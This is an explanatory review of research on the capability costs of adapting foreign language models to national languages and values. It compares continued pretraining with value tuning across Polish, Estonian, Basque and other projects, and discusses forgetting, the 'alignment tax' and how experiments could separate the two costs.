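# Language adaptation and value tuning of AI models: is their capability cost one cost or two?

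## What are the two kinds of training, and how different are they in size?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next in a text. Its answers depend on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Localizing a model means adapting it to a country's language, knowledge or values. Developers usually start from an existing foreign model, called the base model, because few countries have enough text to build a good one from scratch.

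*PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of Polish models funded by Poland's Ministry of Digital Affairs. After cleaning, the team had about 140 billion tokens of text, whereas the developers of leading English-centred models use trillions. A model the team trained from scratch on this corpus wrote grammatical Polish, but it invented facts and did much worse on benchmarks than other models of its size. The team then concentrated on adapting existing models, mostly from the American company Meta, which makes the Llama series, and the French company Mistral.

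Adaptation can mean continued pretraining or value tuning. Continued pretraining trains the model on a large body of raw text, much of it in the local language. Value tuning trains it on a small set of example answers, or comparisons between answers, compiled for the values they express. Both change the weights of the same network, and either could in principle damage an ability the model already had.

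An Estonian project shows where each kind of training fits in making a localized model. In *EstLLM*, Dorkin, Purason and colleagues (2026) took Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model that has 8 billion weights and was trained mostly on English text, through the usual three stages. The table gives the data and computing time for each stage. A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour, and the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights.

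| Stage | Data | What the model learns to do | Learning rate | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pretraining | 47.9 billion tokens of raw text | Predict the next token | 0.00005 | 10,592 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 766,000 prompts with answers | Predict the next token of a good answer | 0.00002 | 240 |
| Preference optimization | Pairs of answers, one marked as better | Favour the better answer | 0.0000005 | 26 |

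Continued pretraining took nearly 98 percent of the computing time. Value tuning uses the methods of supervised fine-tuning or preference optimization on data chosen for a different purpose, so it is not a fourth stage.

### Continued pretraining

The data here are documents, with no questions or marked answers. For Basque, Etxaniz, Sainz and colleagues (*Latxa*, 2024) gathered 4.3 million documents: web pages, articles from 33 news sites, the archive of a daily newspaper, Wikipedia and 166 books. The Estonian team used a national corpus of web text, literature and academic writing.

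The task is the same one the base model was first trained on. At every position in a document, the model takes the tokens so far and assigns probabilities to the next one. The loss, the number that training is meant to reduce, is the average of −log P(next token | all earlier tokens) over the whole text. If the model gave the actual next token a probability of one half, the loss at that position is 0.69; if it gave one in a hundred, the loss is 4.6. The text needs no labeling because the right answer at each position is the token that comes next, so this stage can use billions of tokens. After each batch of text, the training program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the loss, then moves it slightly that way. In the basic version, all the weights change.

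Language adaptation can include data outside the target language. Only about a fifth of the tokens in the Estonian run were Estonian. The rest were English, computer code, mathematics and web documents with artificial instructions added. Dorkin and colleagues included this material to preserve the model's existing abilities. Etxaniz and colleagues likewise mixed 500,000 English documents into their Basque text.

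### Supervised fine-tuning

A model that has only been pretrained continues text. If the text is a question, the model may answer it or add three more questions, since both occur in documents. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model on prompts paired with the answers it should give.

The model still predicts one token after another and the loss has the same form, but the loss can now be computed on the answer alone, so the model reads the prompt without being trained to predict it. Kocoń and colleagues trained a model this way on 57,940 Polish examples, about 28 million tokens in all, or some 480 tokens per example.

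In Estonia, the examples included 46,000 questions from the public to a language advice service, with replies from professional linguists. These examples are highly local, but 556,000 of the 766,000 examples in the full set came from an English collection. This kind of fine-tuning teaches a model to be useful in conversation, and it can also teach it values, whether or not anyone intends that. If most of the example answers on immigration are sympathetic to it, the loss falls when the model's answers become sympathetic too.

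### Preference optimization

The last stage trains the model on comparisons. Each item in the dataset contains a prompt, an answer that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. For the Polish dataset, annotators usually ranked four answers to the same prompt from best to worst, which yields up to six pairs. The dataset contains 57,374 pairs. About 10,000 of its examples dealt with controversial or sensitive matters, which the project reserved for annotators with extra training in ethics and safety.

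Those annotators judged answers mainly on correctness and helpfulness, and considered safety and fairness only when answers were otherwise close. So a preference dataset is not necessarily a value dataset, even when it covers divisive subjects. The Estonian project's data was even further from being a value dataset. The project had no Estonian preference data, so it used an English set called HelpSteer3.

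For an example of data made to change values, take the experiment of Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*. They collected 9,453 prompts on eleven contested topics and had another model write two answers to each, one supporting a given position and one opposing it. To a question about how to treat violent criminals, one answer defends the death penalty and the other rejects it. Marking the supporting answers as preferred makes a dataset that pushes one way, and swapping the marks makes one that pushes the other way. (What the push achieved belongs to a later section.)

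Three algorithms turn such pairs into changes of weights:

- PPO, or proximal policy optimization, takes two steps. First a separate model, the reward model, learns from the pairs to give any answer a score. Then the language model writes its own answers to prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty grows as the language model drifts from the reference model, which is a fixed copy of the model as it stood at the start. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one model's output probabilities have moved from another's.
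- DPO, or direct preference optimization, does without the reward model and learns from the written pairs themselves. It measures how much the probability of each answer has risen or fallen relative to the reference model, and adjusts the weights so that the preferred answer gains on the rejected one. Only the difference between the two counts. The preferred answer can even become less likely, provided the rejected one falls further.
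- SimPO, or simple preference optimization, drops the reference model as well. It compares the average log-probability per token of the two answers and asks the preferred one to lead by a fixed margin.

These methods can change weights throughout the network, not just in a part dedicated to values. Bhatia and colleagues let every weight change in both fine-tuning and preference optimization, as in ordinary continued pretraining. Many projects with less computing power use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to them. LoRA can be used at any of the three stages and reduces the number of parameters that training has to adjust.

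### What counts as forgetting, and what counts as a value

*Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines catastrophic forgetting as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones. For a localized model, the earlier tasks might be reading English, doing arithmetic, or in-context learning, which is the ability to work out a task from a few examples in the prompt without any change to the weights. The basic way to measure forgetting is to run the same test on the base model and the adapted one and compare the results.

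Values need a different measure because there is no right answer to score. Bhatia and colleagues instead record the stance an answer takes on a topic. For example, they use the question "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", where the topic is immigration. An answer in favour of stopping immigration opposes the topic, an answer against stopping it supports the topic, and an answer that takes no side is neutral. "What is the current immigration rate?" would not work as a test question because it asks for a fact.

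A single answer is weak evidence of a model's values, because the model may answer differently on a second try. The authors therefore define a model's value on a topic as a distribution, meaning the average probability of support, neutrality and opposition over many questions and answers. As an invented example, a model might be 60 percent support, 30 percent neutral and 10 percent opposed on immigration. Their test has 550 questions, fifty on each of the eleven topics, which they derived from prompts by people in 75 countries. The model answers each question five times, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classifies the answers. Two of the authors checked a sample of 100 and agreed with 92 percent of its classifications.

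This definition covers only the values a model expresses, not whether it holds a view in some deeper sense. It is also fairly coarse, since a refusal to discuss abortion and a careful account of both sides both count as neutral. But it does separate values from skills, which are easy to confuse. A model can shift from neutral to supportive on immigration, which changes its values in this sense, without losing any skill. It can also lose the ability to follow the examples in a prompt while its stances stay the same.

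### Counting the tokens

How large is each kind of training? The Basque recipe offers a convenient case, because its authors published the settings and a second study reused them. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, trained Llama 2 7B for 10,000 steps. Each step used 256 sequences of 4,096 tokens:

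10,000 × 256 × 4,096 ≈ 10.5 billion token positions.

These figures count a token each time the model trains on it. Etxaniz and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps of about a million tokens each, using 4.2 billion tokens of Basque and 0.9 billion of English, so their model went through the data about twice.

For value tuning, take the 9,453 prompts with two answers each. Bhatia and colleagues passed over their preference data three times. They do not give an average answer length, so suppose 250 tokens, which is a longish paragraph or two:

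9,453 × 2 × 250 × 3 ≈ 14 million token positions.

The Basque run is then about 740 times as large, or roughly 700 to 1.

The least certain part of this estimate is the assumed answer length, but the training settings capped answers at 1,024 tokens. If every answer had reached that cap, the total would be 58 million tokens, and the Basque run would be 180 times as large. If we also count the prompts and assume every sequence reached its limit of 2,048 tokens, the Basque run is still 90 times as large. The estimate applies to DPO and SimPO, which train on existing answers. Under PPO, the model generates new answers during training, so the count would depend on how much it writes.

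Counting in tokens also overstates the relative size of the Basque training. The Llama 2 tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, uses about 3.4 tokens per Basque word, while Kocoń and colleagues found that the Llama 3.1 tokenizer uses only 1.5 per English word. Counted in words, the 700 to 1 ratio shrinks by about half.

Other projects suggest that the gap is not unique to this pairing. One pass over the Polish corpus is 5,000 times as long as one pass over the Polish instruction examples. In the Estonian project, continued pretraining used about 400 times as much computing time as preference optimization. Neither of the smaller datasets was made to change values, but both show the scale of the later training stages.

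A larger token count does not by itself mean that a run does more damage. Elhady and colleagues found that when they left English out of the Basque mixture, the weights moved further in the first ten steps than in all 10,000 steps with English included. Ten steps is about 10.5 million token positions, which is less than the value dataset supplies. A run as short as value tuning can therefore move the weights a long way if the data and settings produce large updates. In practice, the settings often keep updates small. The Estonian team's learning rate for preference optimization was a hundredth of its rate for continued pretraining, and both PPO and DPO use the starting model as a reference. What a model forgets also depends on which abilities relied on the weights that moved.

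Chen and colleagues say that continual learning in language models depends strongly on the training stage. During continued pretraining, the difficulty is to absorb new knowledge while the kind of text changes. During alignment, their name for the preference stage, it is to handle shifting preferences and safety constraints. A skill lost in one stage might make the other harder, or it might have no effect. Researchers therefore have to measure the two capability losses separately before adding them up, and test whether the abilities a model loses in continued pretraining limit how far value tuning can change its stances.

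## Why are the two costs treated as one?

Many national AI projects start from somebody else's model. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, an essay by a co-author of an index of government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, counts 50 efforts to make language models. Of the 40 whose developers disclose their method, 17 started from scratch, 19 started from an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) and 4 did both. Developers of the 23 projects that used an open-weight model need to know the capability cost of adapting it, but some of the literature they might consult does not separate the cost of language adaptation from that of value tuning.

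### How writers merge them

Ibrahimzade and Tabasaransky (2026) give an unusually direct example of treating the two costs as one in a theoretical paper, *Cross-Lingual Transfer and Parameter-Efficient Adaptation in the Turkic Language Family*. They write that when developers adapt models to "new tasks or languages", the "parameter updates may inadvertently degrade previously learned capabilities". This wording covers both training a model on ten billion tokens of Kazakh and tuning its values on a few thousand answers about marriage. The paper is about language, so the wording misleads only if someone applies it to values.

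Clear statements of this kind are rare. More often, writers use one name for both costs. "Alignment tax" usually means the capability a model loses when developers train it to behave as they want. *MemSFT* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for a loss that alignment itself suffers when a model is trained on specialist subjects. The team fine-tuned Qwen3 models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, on biology, geoscience and law. The biology set had 500,000 examples, many of them DNA and protein sequences, and was meant to teach expertise, not values. The 8-billion-weight model's biology score rose from 5 to 37, while its average on five general benchmarks fell from 80.6 to 67.0. *MemSFT* calls this loss an alignment tax because the new training erodes abilities that earlier alignment stages had built up, such as following instructions.

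Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026) merge the terms from the other direction. In *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, they study preference optimization and classify the alignment tax it causes as "a form of catastrophic forgetting".

Some writers do distinguish forgetting from the alignment tax. A table in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) attributes forgetting to continued pretraining and sequential fine-tuning, and the alignment tax to preference optimization. In that table, forgetting destroys an ability, while the alignment tax suppresses it. By this distinction, the biology losses would be forgetting. The division is probably too simple, since it takes separate tests to tell a lost ability from a suppressed one.

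The policy papers group the two kinds of training together more than they group the costs. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a guide for governments, puts continued pretraining, LoRA, instruction tuning and safety tuning under one option called tuning. It says tuning lets a government keep a foreign model's general abilities "while injecting local knowledge, norms, and constraints". Its caveat is that developers disclose little about most open models. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025) describes national models as "either developed from scratch or fine-tuned", so "fine-tuned" covers every kind of adaptation.

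The same habit appears in commentary. Brookings' *Latam-GPT and the search for AI sovereignty* (2025) uses "fine-tuning" both for teaching a model Argentine slang and for adapting it to national tax filings, and warns that the result inherits the base model's "embedded cultural biases". That warning is about values the model keeps, not skills it loses. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026) lists foreign values and weak performance in local languages together as reasons why governments hesitate to rely on outside developers. Readers who have learned to see language and values as one problem with one remedy will naturally take a warning about forgetting to apply to the whole remedy.

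### The same subtraction, on the same tests

There are also good technical reasons for the merger. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, define the alignment tax as

tax = Φ(model before safety training) − Φ(model after safety training),

where Φ is the score on a set of general tests. Kim and colleagues first average a model's scores on several benchmarks, each scaled from 0 to 1, and call the average C. Their measure is

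F = C(reference model) − C(trained model),

and their name for F is catastrophic forgetting. A positive F means the model got worse.

Chen and colleagues give one formula for forgetting at every training stage. A model learns T tasks in turn, and a(k, j) is its score on task j after it has trained on task k. The forgetting rate is

1/(T − 1) × Σ max [a(k, j) − a(T, j)],

where the sum runs over the earlier tasks j = 1 to T − 1, and the maximum over k = j to T − 1. In words: for each earlier task, take the best score the model ever reached, subtract its final score, and average the results. With one old task and one new one, T is 2 and only a single term remains, a(1, 1) − a(2, 1). This is again the score before minus the score after, which is also how researchers compare a base model with its Basque or Estonian version. The subtraction keeps no record of what kind of training came in between.

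The tests for the two costs also overlap. Chen and colleagues name MMLU and GSM8K as common checks for forgetting after continued pretraining. *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (Drayson, 2026) uses GSM8K and IFEval to test a model adapted for Britain. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark for the misbehaviour that fine-tuning can cause, averages the changes from the base model on GSM8K, IFEval and a science quiz.

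| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Used after language adaptation or localization | Used after safety tuning or in studies of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | Chen and colleagues | Sun and colleagues |
| GSM8K | Solve school maths problems | Chen and colleagues; Drayson | *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* |
| IFEval | Obey instructions a program can check, such as a word count | Drayson | Sun and colleagues; *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* |

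Using the same tests for both kinds of training is sensible, because a user who wants help with arithmetic does not care which stage damaged the model's arithmetic. But equal drops in score may not reflect equal damage, or damage of the same kind. In the biology experiment, scores fell by 13.5 points on average, but by 37 points on IFEval and only 2 on a test of Chinese exam questions. Scores can also drop when there is hardly any damage. In *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026), accuracy at extracting items from company filings appeared to fall to 62 percent after preference tuning, but was 99 percent once the scoring program accepted "1" for "Item 1".

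Sun and colleagues treat the tax as largely the result of new training interfering with old abilities, but they do not claim "that all alignment degradation has a single cause". Poorly chosen data, too many refusals, the training settings and the benchmarks can also contribute.

Kim and colleagues' method also makes a single budget seem natural. They measure the alignment gain, R, as the rise in the share of unseen answer pairs for which the model gives the preferred answer the higher probability. They then look for the training data that maximizes R − F, so a point of lost capability (F) cancels a point of alignment gain. In their experiments, though, the same preference training produces both R and F, so the trade-off doesn't show whether a model that lost skills while learning Polish has less room left for new values.

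### When only the first and last scores appear

Suppose a base model averages 70 on general benchmarks, then 62 after continued pretraining on the new language, 66 after supervised fine-tuning, and 65 after preference optimization on value data. If the developer publishes only the 70 and the 65, readers see a loss of 5 points. They can't tell that language training lowered the score by 8, supervised fine-tuning raised it by 4, and value tuning lowered it by 1. These numbers are invented, but any comparison of only two scores combines the effects of every stage between them.

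Jupiter-N is a case in which nobody can separate the two costs. The British company Locai Labs made it by adapting Nemotron 3 Super, a 120-billion-weight model from the chipmaker Nvidia. The company wanted better performance at a computer terminal, support for Welsh, and what Drayson calls UK cultural alignment. It shuffled nine datasets into one corpus and trained the model on it once with LoRA. Another model wrote the cultural set, which has 1,410 examples and 1.4 million tokens, using a database of social norms. The three Welsh sets have 45.7 million tokens, about 33 times as many. Drayson also added replay data, meaning examples from the base model's training or answers it had generated, to limit forgetting.

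The main results compare the base model with the finished one. GSM8K went from 93.6 to 94.0, and IFEval stayed at 90.2 with the model's step-by-step reasoning switched on. The cultural data may still have reduced the model's capability, because the replay data may have made up for the loss. The benefit of the cultural data is also unclear, since Drayson acknowledges that the project has no human evaluation of the cultural grounding.

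Drayson's trial runs on a smaller model, with 4 billion weights, show how easily a loss can be attributed to the wrong cause. With reasoning switched off, the base model scored 83.7 on IFEval. A version trained with replay data and no Welsh scored 80.0, and the version with translated Welsh conversations scored 76.9. Drayson reports the whole 6.8-point drop as the result with Welsh data, but the version trained without Welsh also lost 3.7 points. Every trial run included the cultural examples and examples that taught the model its new name, so no comparison isolates their effect. Drayson also warns that the training settings changed between runs and that the runs are not a controlled experiment.

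A controlled experiment would be fairly cheap. The full run took nine and a quarter hours on eight processors, or 74 GPU-hours, and the datasets are public. Someone could train one copy of the base model on the Welsh data, a second on the cultural data and a third on both, then calculate

extra loss = loss from both − (loss from Welsh + loss from culture).

A result near zero would mean the two costs are additive, while a clearly positive result would mean each kind of training makes the other more damaging.

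### The argument in three steps

Even a positive result would not prove that lost capability limits how far values can change. That takes a longer argument, which none of these works sets out in full. Put as strongly as possible, it runs:

1. **Localization loses capability.** Each further round of training on local text overwrites more of what the base model could do. Mixing in English or replay data slows the loss but does not stop it.
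2. **Deeper value change needs more localization.** The base model formed its values from trillions of mostly foreign tokens. A few thousand tuned answers may change its stance on the topics they cover, but only a large body of local text can change the assumptions underneath.
3. **So capability loss caps value change.** A country will accept only so much damage to the model. It has to stop localizing at that point, even if the model's values are still largely foreign.

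The reasoning holds if a single quantity determines both effects. Let d be the amount of localization, L(d) the capability lost and V(d) the change in values, where L and V both increase with d. If the largest acceptable loss is reached at d*, the values can change by at most V(d*).

But localization involves at least two quantities, the amount of local text (d) and the amount of value tuning (t). The change in values, V(d, t), depends on both, so a limit on local text restricts it only if more value tuning cannot make up for less text. This is easy to miss because "localization" means training on a language in the first step and whatever changes a model's values in the second.

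The first step has to hold only for the recipes that countries use, and developers can check it with ordinary benchmarks. The second step needs evidence. Lu and colleagues lend it some plausibility when they write that building from scratch is the most expensive option but gives a government control over "the values and knowledge embedded in the system". Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Ji and colleagues that aligned models are "elastic", meaning that later fine-tuning can move their behaviour back towards what they learned in pretraining. If pretraining affects behaviour that strongly, more pretraining might be the way to change it.

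The closest thing to direct support for treating the two costs as one comes from Chen and colleagues, who argue that training stages interact. Badly designed continued pretraining, they say, can worsen forgetting during later fine-tuning, and poor fine-tuning can destabilize alignment. This is a reason to look for a link between the two costs, but it does not establish that changing a model's values requires more local text.

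To test the second step, researchers could give several copies of one base model different amounts of local-language pretraining, from none to tens of billions of tokens. They would then tune every copy on the same value dataset, question it in the local language on topics the dataset left out, and record its stances. They would also have to check each copy's general skills, since a damaged model may answer a value question differently because it can no longer follow the question. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* takes a similar precaution by flagging a result as possibly confounded if capability falls by more than 5 points while misbehaviour rises.

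The second step would gain support if stances moved further in the copies trained on more local text, and extra value tuning could not close the gap. It would also gain support if stances moved equally far in all the copies at first, but only the copies with more local pretraining kept their new stances through later training. It would fail if stances moved just as far in the copy with no local pretraining and lasted through later training, with that copy's general skills nearly intact. Heavy language training that left a model's stances unchanged would also count against it, and Indian regional models offer evidence on whether this happens.

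## What does continued pretraining on a local language cost?

The capability a model loses in language training is easiest to measure when the model has had no other training since its original pretraining. Elhady and colleagues took such models and trained them further on Basque, Arabic or Indonesian, using 4.5 to 4.7 billion tokens of text in each language. Each time, they trained one version on the local language alone and another on a mixture in which 20 percent of the tokens were English. Most runs started from Llama 2 7B, whose developers report that Indonesian made up 0.03 percent of its pretraining data, and Basque and Arabic less than 0.005 percent each.

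### A test without sentences

To pass a multiple-choice exam in Basque, a model has to know Basque and the subject, and it has to work out from a few sample questions in the prompt that it should answer with a letter. If it loses this last ability, in-context learning, it can fail even when it knows the content.

To measure in-context learning separately, Elhady and colleagues built a test called Copain, which contains no sentences in any language. A prompt might show "85, 24, 63: 85" and "29, 47, 79: 79", followed by "19, 81, 88:", and the model must infer that the answer is the largest number. Other tasks call for the smallest or median number, the only even or odd number, or the letter that comes first or last in the alphabet. Each of the seven tasks has 150 items, and only an exact match counts as correct.

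Random guessing would score about 31 percent, because five of the tasks offer three choices and two offer four. Llama 2 7B scored 44.67 before any extra training, so its initial ability was modest.

| Base model and language | Copain: before | Copain: local text only | Copain: with English | Local exams: before | Local exams: local text only | Local exams: with English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
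| Llama 2 7B, Basque | 44.67 | 20.12 | 43.43 | 27.43 | 28.89 | 34.14 |
| Llama 2 7B, Arabic | 44.67 | 23.80 | 32.60 | 32.45 | 32.67 | 34.34 |
| Llama 2 7B, Indonesian | 44.67 | 27.34 | 30.79 | 26.65 | 26.92 | 30.79 |
| Llama 2 13B, Basque | 49.23 | 29.43 | 47.80 | 29.52 | 35.20 | 42.52 |
| Gemma 2 9B, Basque | 51.90 | 43.59 | 50.23 | 42.22 | 45.95 | 49.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Basque | 41.32 | 41.19 | 42.04 | 42.31 | 54.84 | 55.75 |

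After training on Basque alone, Llama 2 7B scored 20.12 on Copain, worse than random guessing. This suggests that the model often no longer chose from the listed answers. When the training data also included English, it scored 43.43, almost as high as before the training.

Yet both versions had learned to predict Basque text about equally well, so a developer who watched only the loss on that text would have missed the damage. Their perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss and falls as predictions improve, dropped from 23.64 to 3.58 without English and to 3.35 with it.

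The damage also affected the model's performance in Basque. The version trained without English scored 28.89 percent on the Basque exams, where random guessing gives about 25.6 percent, so it had gained very little usable skill. On school maths problems in Basque, the original model solved 2.4 percent, the version trained with English 9.6 percent and the version trained without it 1.9 percent.

Adding English helped less in the other two languages. Llama 2 7B still lost 12 points on Copain after training on the Arabic mixture and 14 after the Indonesian one. The Indonesian figure matches the same model's exam score, so it may be a copying error. Elhady and colleagues acknowledge that adding English does not work in every case, but they do not explain why it worked so much better for Basque.

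### The first steps do most of the damage

When the Basque model was trained without English text, its Copain score fell almost to zero within the first few of 10,000 training steps, when its weights were changing fastest. The score then climbed slowly but ended at less than half its original level. When English was included, the score slipped a little over the first 2,000 steps and then stayed flat. The difference appeared much later in the exam scores. The version trained with English gained 8 points between steps 2,000 and 4,000, while the other version's score never rose sharply.

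Elhady and colleagues concluded that the sudden switch of language causes the loss, and tested this by including English in only the first 1,000 steps. The final model scored 42.94 on Copain and 35.12 on the Basque exams, about the same as with English throughout. So English seems to help mainly by making the switch less abrupt, and isn't needed for the rest of training.

Cutting the learning rate to a tenth did not have the same effect. Without English, the Copain score still fell to 29.43, and the model did not learn to predict Basque as well. LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed, preserved the skill better. After LoRA training on Basque alone, the model scored 39.61 on Copain. But its exam score rose only from 27.43 to 28.03, even though its perplexity had fallen to 3.68.

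The LoRA model kept most of its in-context learning ability and still did badly on the exams, which complicates the explanation that losing this ability lowers exam scores. Learning enough Basque probably also required larger changes to the model's weights, which is close to how Elhady and colleagues interpret the result.

### The loss depends on the base model and on the test

Llama 3.1 8B lost almost no in-context learning, even without English in the training data, as its Copain score only fell from 41.32 to 41.19. Elhady and colleagues suggest that newer models suffer less because they already predict Basque fairly well, so the switch is less abrupt. This can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma 2 9B started with a similar Basque perplexity (2.28, against 2.18 for Llama 3.1) and lost 8 points. However, the two perplexities are hard to compare because the models split text into tokens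 differently.

Continued pretraining can make Llama 3.1 8B worse at English. When Dorkin and colleagues trained one version of the same base model on Estonian alone, its average on three English tests fell from 76.9 to 67.0, and its score on exam questions fell from 64.9 to 50.2. The Basque and Estonian runs used different data and settings, so the comparison is loose. But it shows why one test is not enough, since a model can still find the largest number in a list after becoming much worse at English exams.

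The main Estonian run, which mixed in English, code and maths, lost far less in English, averaging 75.4, 1.5 points below the base model. It also did better in Estonian, averaging 69.5 against 64.1 for the Estonian-only version and 54.0 for the base model. The mixed run was longer, and Dorkin and colleagues did not test its ingredients separately, so the better results could be due to the maths or the code as much as to the English.

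### At which stage do the Estonian scores fall?

The 1.5-point drop isolates the effect of continued pretraining, because the team ran the same tests in the same way before and after that stage. The effects of the later stages are harder to separate. Dorkin and colleagues report supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization together, on six English tests in which the models had to write out their answers. In the earlier tests, the scoring program compared the probabilities of the possible answers, so subtracting one average from the other would be meaningless.

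Meta's own chat version of Llama 3.1 8B averaged 68.8 on the six tests, and the Estonian chat model averaged 63.3. This 5.5-point gap looks like a larger loss than 1.5 points, but the two models had different chat training, so part of the gap may come from skills the Estonian model was never taught rather than skills it lost.

A further experiment supports this reading. The team calculated how Meta's chat training had changed each weight of the original model, and added half of that change to the Estonian chat model. Its score on GSM8K, a test of school maths, rose from 72.0 to 77.3, and its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, rose from 75.3 to 81.7, both slightly above the scores of Meta's model. If language training had destroyed the underlying abilities, adding weight changes made for a different model would probably not have restored them so easily. But the Estonian model's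 score stayed at about 36 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, compared with 52 for Meta's model.

The version trained only on Estonian received the same kind of addition but still averaged just 45.2, with 48.7 on GSM8K. Its continued pretraining seems to have done damage that the addition could not repair. Even so, Estonian speakers who compared its conversations with the mixed model's had no significant preference overall, and favoured the mixed model only for following a series of instructions.

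Some finished national models have lost far more. *Made in Hungary* (Osváth, Molnár and colleagues, 2026) retested three Hungarian adaptations whose developers had not measured forgetting. PULI Trio-Q Chat scored 82.6 on GSM8K, compared with 88.6 for its base model. Racka-4B fell further, from 94.3 to 67.8 on GSM8K and from 92.0 to 29.9 on a programming test. Its developers had trained it with LoRA, so LoRA does not guarantee that a model retains its abilities. All three adaptations started from models already tuned for chat, so these drops include lost chat behaviour as well as lost underlying skill.

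### Where the forgetting sits

A model forgets some things faster than others. *Replay on Demand* (Thede, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trained recent models on German and tracked their loss on different categories of general text. With 17 percent replay data, the average loss of Qwen3.5 9B on general text rose by only 0.035. But in Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 12B, the categories with the most forgetting without replay also had the most with it. Each extra unit of forgetting in a category without replay corresponded to 0.93 of an extra unit at 17 percent replay. When the training program chose replay texts according to how much the model had forgotten, that figure fell to 0.39, so some kinds of knowledge need more protection than others.

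**Middle layers.** A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each with its own weights. In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) looked for the layers responsible for forgetting in Gemma 3 4B, a 34-layer Google model. After they trained it on 25 billion tokens in 32 languages, its average score across those languages on a multiple-choice reading test fell from 69.9 to 60.2 percent. They then restored the original weights in six neighbouring layers at a time and kept the new weights in the rest.

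Restoring layers 10 to 15, counting from zero, produced the largest recovery in reading comprehension: 5.9 points, about three-fifths of what the model had lost. It also lowered translation quality by 3.5 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Translation had improved from 33.3 to 53.7 during the same training, and some of that improvement evidently depended on these middle layers. Restoring the late layers, 27 to 32, changed comprehension by only 0.4 points but lowered translation quality by 18.5 points.

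Ahuja and Blevins also trained a separate model for each of five language families, on 5 billion tokens each. These models averaged 69.6 on the reading test, almost no loss. The joint model lost more, but it differed from the family models in both the number of languages and the training schedule, so this comparison can't show which caused the larger loss. A better-controlled comparison is between family models with and without layers 10 to 15 frozen. Freezing those layers raised the reading score to 71.1, above the original model's. It made perplexity in the new languages only slightly worse, at 7.56 instead of 7.30, compared with 10.19 for the original model.

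In one of the family models, much of the apparent loss of translation skill came from blank answers. After the model was trained on Austronesian languages such as Javanese and Samoan, its translation score fell from 33.8 to 25.0, and 57.5 percent of its answers were blank. Restoring a few late layers cut the blanks to 7 percent and raised the score to 40.3.

**Output embeddings.** *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) traced another part of the damage to the end of the network. To predict the next token, a model condenses the text so far into a list of numbers, h. It then compares h with a stored list for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's output embedding. The closer the match, the higher the token's probability.

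Suppose the model is training on Korean, and an English word never appears. At every position, the word is a wrong answer. The gradient, which tells the training program how to change a token's output embedding, is

(p − y) × h,

where p is the probability the model gave the token, and y is 1 if the token was correct and 0 if not. For the absent English word, y is always 0, so each step pushes its probability down. The pushes are tiny because p is tiny, but they all point in much the same direction. Adam, the standard method for turning gradients into weight changes, divides each gradient's running average by its typical size. A small push that keeps its direction therefore becomes a step of nearly full size, and the English word's embedding drifts steadily away from where it was.

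To find out how much forgetting this drift causes, Han and colleagues froze one group of weights at their original values and trained the rest. They measured forgetting as the rise in loss on English text and code after 40 million tokens of Korean. In five models with about 0.4 to 1.4 billion weights, freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31 to 51 percent of the forgetting, and the models learned Korean just as well. Freezing the same number of weights in the body of the network removed at most 12 percent.

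Changes in the body of the model also contribute to forgetting. When Han and colleagues froze the body weights that had received larger gradients, they removed 26 to 57 percent of the forgetting in the same five models, but also lost up to 41 percent of the Korean learning. The harmful and useful changes in the body are therefore hard to separate. The experiments were also much shorter than a national project's training, as the Basque run was about 260 times as long. But damping the same drift removed 60 and 65 percent of the forgetting in models with 6.9 and 12 billion weights, so the effect also occurs in larger models.

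Han and colleagues argue that developers can rank corpora by their risk of causing forgetting before training, by measuring what share of ordinary text consists of tokens the new corpus rarely contains. For Qwen2.5 0.5B, the shares were 51 percent for a maths corpus, 53 for code and 61 for Korean. Forgetting followed the same order, with the loss rising by 0.03, 0.18 and 0.63. But the Korean run used a learning rate more than three times as high as the code run's. In a separate set of runs at the lower rate, Korean training raised the loss by only 0.14. The test texts differed slightly, but the learning rate may explain the ranking as much as the vocabulary does.

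The drift also helps explain why LoRA preserves skills, since it normally leaves the output embeddings frozen. When Han and colleagues let them change during LoRA training on Korean, forgetting in the same Qwen model rose from 0.12 to 2.82. Undoing the drift after full training reversed less than 5 percent of the forgetting. By then the same embeddings also held changes that compensated for the drift, so removing the drift disrupted those changes.

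This cause of forgetting should matter less when the new data uses tokens the model is already well trained on. Han and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning on English instructions with fine-tuning on Korean ones. Damping the drift in the output embeddings removed 30 to 43 percent of the forgetting after the Korean instructions, but only 6 to 15 percent after the English ones. Neither dataset was made to change values, but by the same reasoning, value examples in English would largely avoid this kind of damage, while a Korean translation might not.

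## What does tuning on a small set of values or preferences cost?

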